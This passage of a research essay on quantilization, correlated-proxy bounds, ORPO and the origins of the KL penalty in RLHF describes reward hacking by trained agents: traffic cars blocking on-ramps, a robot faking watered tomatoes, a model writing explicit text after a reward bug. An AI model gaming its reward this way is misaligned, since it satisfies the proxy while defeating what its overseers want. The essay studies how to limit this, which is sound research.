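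In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* reached at any *n* up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 per cent for ln *M*, 80.3 per cent for √*M* and 57.1 per cent for *M*. When they added noise to the labels, ln *M* fitted slightly better than √(ln *M*). The results therefore rule out fast growth but only weakly favour √(ln *M*) over ln *M*. They also found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer cannot do.

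### What counts as a reasonable proxy?

Other researchers have tried to define when a proxy is safe to optimize. They usually use the term reward hacking for behaviour that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a strict standard, under which a proxy is safe only if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

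Almost no proxy reward passes this test. Suppose a cleaning robot can leave a room dirty, tidy or spotless. The true rewards are 0, 0.6 and 1, and the proxy rewards are 0, 0.4 and 1, so both put the three results in the same order. A robot that tosses a coin between dirty and spotless averages 0.5 on either scale. This is better than always leaving the room tidy according to the proxy, but worse according to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy passes only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

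Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work look for proxies that are safe in a probabilistic sense or under limited optimization. Taylor's cost bound is already a result of this kind, but they mention quantilizers only in a list of possible alternatives to optimizing a reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a looser standard in *Correlated Proxies*. Like Taylor, they assume that a proxy tracks what its designers want in ordinary circumstances. They therefore call a reward an *r*-correlated proxy if it has a correlation of *r* > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

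In one traffic simulator, for example, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The designers want short journeys, and the proxy rewards high average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed is associated with shorter journeys. But an agent that maximizes average speed uses its cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the drivers behind those cars wait indefinitely.

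### A lower bound on the true reward

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let *G* be a policy's gain in average true reward over the base policy, and *P* its gain in average proxy reward, both in standard deviations under the base policy. If the policy stays within what the base policy might do, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

*G* ≥ (1/*r*) × (*P* − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, or the policy's average probability ratio minus 1. The proof has four steps:

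1. Rescale both rewards so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy.
2. Subtract *r* times the true reward from the proxy. What remains is the proxy's error, which has a variance of 1 − *r*².
3. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that a change of policy can shift the average error by at most the square root of its variance times χ².
4. Attribute the rest of the proxy gain to the true reward, and divide by *r*.

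The theorem covers quantilizers, though Laidlaw and colleagues do not apply it to them. For a single decision, a *q*-quantilizer has a χ² divergence of 1/*q* − 1. The table shows the guarantee when the correlation is 0.9 and proxy rewards follow a normal distribution.

| *q* | Proxy gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
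| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 4.34 | −1.86 |

Designers who knew the correlation could therefore choose *q* without estimating the average hidden harm. Here they would pick a *q* of about 0.2.

Rare disasters are a problem for this method too. In the invented trading example, the crash is improbable but does more damage than it earns, and it dominates the correlation between profit and true reward, which is almost exactly −1 across the human trader's actions. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, profit is therefore not a proxy, so the theorem does not apply, though Taylor's bound still does. Designers whose sample of trades included no crash would measure a correlation of exactly 1 and calculate from the formula that they needed no penalty.

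### Penalizing states instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theorem into a training method by subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. They calculate χ² from the policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action, with less weight on the distant future. The KL penalty in RLHF compares only action probabilities.

The difference matters because small changes in behaviour can add up. In a simulator of patients with diabetes, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but over time its patients' blood glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

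Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action probabilities cannot give a general guarantee, however designers scale it. In their counterexample, an agent can slip from a good state into a bad one that it can never leave. Suppose the base policy has a 1 per cent chance of slipping at each step and another policy has a 2 per cent chance. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy spends about half its time in the bad state, and the other policy spends about two-thirds. Smaller probabilities and a longer horizon produce nearly the same shift with an even smaller difference in action probabilities.

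The two kinds of penalty are identical for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, but they differ for agents that act over many steps in a world that also changes for reasons other than their actions.

Kosoy's quantilal control penalizes the largest ratio between two policies' visits to any state, while Laidlaw and colleagues in effect penalize the average ratio.

An agent cannot calculate these ratios directly in a complicated environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratios. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO.

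#### Results in five environments

Besides traffic and diabetes, they tested three settings. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political damage caused by lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler made all of them appear watered. In RLHF, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

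| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

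Training without a penalty produced reward hacking every time. The state-based penalty helped most in the diabetes and tomato tasks, where the agent performed nearly as well as, or slightly better than, one trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty closed only about a tenth of the gap.

In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty by 0.13, less than the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty (0.27). The KL penalty did far better than no penalty. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because the unpenalized model trained well past its peak, and stopping it early might have helped as much as the KL penalty did.

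For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength that gave the highest true reward. Developers who do not know the true reward could not choose this way, so these figures show each method at its best.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this work by treating the true reward as an opponent's choice. The opponent may pick any reward whose correlation with the proxy is *r*, and the agent looks for the policy that does best against the worst choice. In the same units as before, the true gain in this worst case is

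*rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *P*²).

This is the exact minimum for a given correlation, so it is never below Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. For the 0.1-quantilizer in the earlier table, it raises the guarantee only from 0.50 to 0.52.

The reasoning is the same as in Taylor's analysis of the worst hidden harm, but assumes different knowledge. If designers know only the average hidden harm, they do best with a quantilizer. If they know the correlation instead, then in the worst case, the error is spread over everything the agent does more often than the base policy, which gives a chi-squared penalty.

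The table compares the new method, Max-Min, with Liu and colleagues' own runs of ORPO. The worst-case rewards are in standard deviations, and the true rewards are in each environment's units.

| Environment | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min | True reward, base policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
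| Diabetes | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| RLHF | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

Max-Min had a higher worst-case reward than ORPO in all five environments, as it was trained to. ORPO had a higher true reward in three of the five. But in the pandemic simulator, ORPO scored below the base policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition.

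Part of ORPO's weakness came from poor estimates of the ratios. When Liu and colleagues trained its discriminator for longer, its worst case in traffic improved from −19,600 to −13,500. They also had to choose *r* by trial and error, settling on values from 0.3 to 0.9 in different environments. They know of no principled way to choose it, so *r* is hard to set, as *q* is in quantilization.

### How papers cite quantilization

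Nine papers on overoptimization, reward hacking and best-of-*n* sampling give a rough idea of how researchers in this area treat Taylor's work.

| Use of Taylor's work | Papers |
|---|---|
| No citation | Liu and colleagues; Aouad and colleagues; Beirami and colleagues; Huang and colleagues (2025); Aminian and colleagues; Sriraman and Block |
| A mention in one sentence | Gao and colleagues; Laidlaw and colleagues; Skalse and colleagues (workshop version) |
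| Use of the definition or a theorem | None |
| Experimental comparison | None |

Three papers mention quantilization briefly. Gao and colleagues cite Taylor's work, along with Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupted rewards, as examples of general approaches to reducing overoptimization. Laidlaw and colleagues list quantilizers alongside mild optimization and penalties for side effects. Skalse and colleagues list quantilizers with imitation learning and constrained reinforcement learning.

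Researchers outside this group have used the idea more fully. Turner and Tadepalli prove a theorem about quantilizers, and Cohen and colleagues discuss how quantilizers relate to KL penalties. All of these researchers work on the long-term risks of AI, a field where Taylor's proposal is better known.

Nine papers are a small sample, and none of them is a survey. Counting citations can also miss uses of the idea, since Sriraman and Block derive a policy identical to a quantilizer without citing Taylor. It can also include papers that the idea may not have affected, such as those that only name it in a list of alternatives.

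Gao and colleagues could have run an experimental comparison with very little extra work. They had already ranked up to 60,000 answers per question by proxy reward, and they calculated the results for smaller values of *n* by averaging gold rewards over that ranking with different weights. With 60,000 answers, the gold reward of a 0.01-quantilizer is approximately the unweighted average of the gold rewards of the top 600.

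## Where did the KL penalty in language-model training come from?

The KL penalty came to language models from control theory, through a 2016 project that taught a neural network to write melodies. That project's paper does not cite Taylor, nor do the four later papers that brought the penalty to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions. The researchers shared Taylor's worry that a reward can be wrong, but they also wanted fluent and varied output. Safety researchers later compared the penalty with quantilization.

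### Melodies and molecules

A network that learns music by predicting the next note tends to wander and repeat itself. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, tried to correct this with reinforcement learning. They trained a network on 30,000 songs and kept a fixed copy of it. They then trained another copy to follow rules of composition, such as staying in key, by maximizing

E_π[*R*]/*c* − KL(π‖*p*),

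where *R* is the reward for following the rules and *p* is the fixed copy's distribution over melodies. Multiplying by *c* gives the objective that developers now use for language models, with *c* as the penalty weight β.

The rules were only a rough measure of good music, so Jaques and colleagues did not want to rely on them entirely. The penalty helped the network keep what it had learned from real songs and kept the melodies varied. In the original network's melodies, 63 per cent of notes were in passages that repeated a note excessively. Training reduced this to almost zero. When the researchers rewarded the network only for following the rules and left out the fixed copy, the original network assigned the resulting notes about the same low probability as notes chosen at random from the 38 options.

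They also trained a network to write chemical formulas for possible drugs. The network could exploit the reward by producing the same trivial molecule repeatedly or by producing long chains of carbon atoms, so they added penalties for such formulas to the reward.

*Sequence Tutor* credits the idea to KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent receives reward but is penalized for departing from a default behavior. The KL-control papers it cites were published between 2007 and 2012, several years before Taylor's paper. It also cites trust-region methods, which keep each training update small by limiting how far the policy diverges from its previous version. Over many updates, the policy can still end up far from where it started.

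### From music to chatbots

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots. The chatbots learned from recorded conversations and could not try out new replies during training. The rewards came from signs that people had enjoyed a conversation, such as when they replied cheerfully or at greater length.

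In this setting, a standard algorithm tends to overestimate the value of replies that rarely occur in the data, and it cannot correct the error. The penalty keeps the chatbot close to replies that the data cover. Jaques and colleagues add that nobody knows the true reward in conversation, and that exploiting an imperfect one can make a chatbot worse. This is close to Taylor's argument for quantilizers.

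The researchers compared the penalty with several methods, one of which was even closer to quantilization. It drew several candidate words from the pretrained model and chose the one with the highest estimated value, which amounts to best-of-*n* sampling one word at a time. They had adapted it from a 2018 method called Batch Constrained Q-learning, and it performed worse than the KL penalty.

### OpenAI's three papers

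Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters in the version they used. They state that they follow the two papers by Jaques and colleagues, and give three reasons for the penalty:

- It encourages varied output.
- It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid.
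- In tasks where people judged only the style of a text, it keeps the text coherent and on topic.

Without the penalty, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly".

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 or 0.03, depending on the dataset. For the style tasks, they adjusted β during training to reach a KL divergence of 6 or 10 nats. A quantilizer with a divergence of 6 nats would have a *q* of about 1 in 400.

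A coding error showed that the KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent without keeping its content acceptable. The error reversed the reward while the model stayed close to natural language. Because the instructions had told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write only such text, whatever the prompt.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, cite the 2019 dialogue paper as their precedent. Their penalty, with β set to 0.05, is meant to keep outputs varied and close to those the reward model was trained on. They also trained models with a range of penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With much weaker penalties, the summaries got worse, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

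Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same approach for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The only reason they give for the penalty is "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Their base distribution was closer to Taylor's trusted human than Ziegler and colleagues' was, because it was a version of GPT-3 that they had first trained on examples of good answers, many written by hired contractors.

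### Did Taylor's work influence the penalty?

The five papers contain no citation, acknowledgement or recollection that would suggest direct influence from quantilization. Their methods show no sign of it either, such as a cap on each probability ratio or a random draw from a top fraction. The closest thing to first-hand testimony is what the researchers wrote about their sources, which points to KL control.

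The OpenAI papers cite work that Everitt co-authored, but only on other subjects. One example is *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which proposes training agents on rewards learned from their users.

| Paper | Precedent for the penalty | Taylor | Everitt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sequence Tutor* (2016) | KL control | Not cited | Not cited |
| Jaques and colleagues (2019) | KL control, *Sequence Tutor* | Not cited | Not cited |
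| Ziegler and colleagues | Both papers above | Not cited | Co-author of one cited paper |
| Stiennon and colleagues | The 2019 dialogue paper | Not cited | Co-author of one cited paper |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Not cited | Co-author of three cited papers |

Missing citations don't rule out influence, because ideas also spread through conversation and other people's papers. The dates would allow it, since Taylor presented the quantilizer paper nine months before *Sequence Tutor* appeared. But Ouyang and colleagues were willing to cite MIRI's work and did not connect it with the penalty. They mention *Corrigibility*, a 2015 MIRI paper on AI systems that accept correction, only as an example of theoretical alignment research.

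John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, two of InstructGPT's developers, cited Taylor later in 2022, in their paper with Leo Gao on reward overoptimization. They therefore knew of quantilizers by then, but OpenAI had already been using the penalty for three years, so the citation is not evidence that the penalty came from Taylor.

The papers cite older sources and give reasons that only partly match Taylor's, as one would expect if the researchers had reached a similar idea independently. Taylor and the OpenAI researchers both expected a proxy reward to fail in unfamiliar situations. But Taylor's argument does not involve variety or coherent text, and limiting the harm from rare actions is not a goal in any of the five papers.

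There is also good evidence that safety researchers later gave the penalty a purpose its developers had not stated. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that developers usually want a model to produce more of some quality, not as much of it as possible, and that a KL penalty helps prevent pure maximization. It also draws on a result by Korbak and colleagues, who showed that training with the penalty approximates Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the initial beliefs and the reward as evidence. Cohen and colleagues explicitly compared the penalty to quantilization in 2024. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, published the same year, still traced the training objective to Jaques's work on "conservative fine-tuning".

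Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty both to prevent gibberish and to keep the model where its reward was reliable. Some people in online discussions say that AI developers arrived at quantilization by accident while trying to prevent gibberish, which is only partly right because it leaves out the second motive. Another commenter argues that the important part of Taylor's paper was the optimality theorem, which the KL penalty does not satisfy, and not the idea of staying near a safe policy.

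### The penalty in 2025 and 2026

Recent textbooks, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), still present the penalty as a standard part of RLHF and give essentially the same reasons for using it that OpenAI gave in 2019 and 2020.

Developers estimate the divergence rather than calculating it exactly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they usually sample text from the model in training and compute its probability under the reference model.

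Published coefficients have not changed much either. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports a small experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the penalty coefficient β set to 0 and 0.04. The higher value is within the range Ziegler and colleagues used, although how strongly a given β constrains the model depends on the scale of the reward. A training step took about 8.6 seconds with the penalty and 7.7 without it, when the program didn't need a reference model.

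The experiment also tested whether training changed the model's choice between short and long versions of sentences unlike those it was trained on. The choice shifted for only one of four sentence types, the genitive ("the king's hat" or "the hat of the king"), and only without the penalty. This is weak evidence from one small model, but it fits the idea that the penalty limits unintended changes.

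Practice differs more when a program checks the answers, as in training on mathematics or code. The RLHF Book's lecture notes that this training has its own best practices for regularization, and developers of reasoning models often drop the KL penalty. OpenAI's original reasons for the penalty help explain why. A learned reward model may be unreliable on unfamiliar text, but a program that checks a sum works equally well on any answer. Developers may also want the model to find ways of reasoning that the base model rarely uses.

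Taylor's reason for staying close to the base distribution would still apply, because even a correct check can miss a hidden harm. For example, a program might pass every test and also delete the user's files. A developer who used the penalty to guard against such harms would have a reason to keep it.

### Other ways to handle a faulty reward

Some methods make the reward estimate more cautious instead of keeping the model close to a base distribution. Jaques and colleagues did both in their dialogue paper. They ran the network five times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so varies its estimate of a reply's value, and used the lowest estimate. This discourages replies whose estimated value is uncertain, but it does not help when all five estimates are wrong in the same way. A quantilizer's cap does not depend on measuring uncertainty.

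Developers can also update the reward model during training. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times, using new human judgements of the language model's latest output. On Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained with a fixed reward model, 64 per cent of the time according to the paper's results table and 71 per cent according to its introduction. But collecting judgements continuously made their quality hard to monitor. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the posts, and people rewarded this, perhaps because they used copying as an easy sign of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting judgements in batches instead.

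### Are deployed models trained like quantilizers?

The comparison with quantilization fits InstructGPT best. Its developers started from a model trained to imitate good human answers, optimized an imperfect reward, and penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. The comparison fits least well when developers train a model against automatic checks without a KL penalty.

Even with a KL penalty, typical settings can let a policy move much further from the base model than a 0.1-quantilizer would. On Stiennon and colleagues' reward scale, a summary that scores one point higher than another should win a human comparison about 73 per cent of the time. If the base model finds the two equally likely, the ideal policy at their β of 0.05 makes the better one about 485 million times as likely as the other. A 0.1-quantilizer makes no output more than ten times as likely as it was under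 the base model. To guarantee the same limit at that β, rewards could span only about 0.12 points, and people would then prefer the best possible summary to the worst only 53 per cent of the time.

Real training does not reach the ideal policy. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues' models were still well short of it after two million training examples, and longer training closed most of the gap. Some of the restraint in practice therefore comes from stopping early, and a developer with more computing power could train longer and lose that restraint without changing β.

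Developers can also train a model in several stages and measure each stage's divergence from the previous stage's model. Even if each of three stages made no answer more than ten times as likely, the final model could give some answers 1,000 times as often as the original did.
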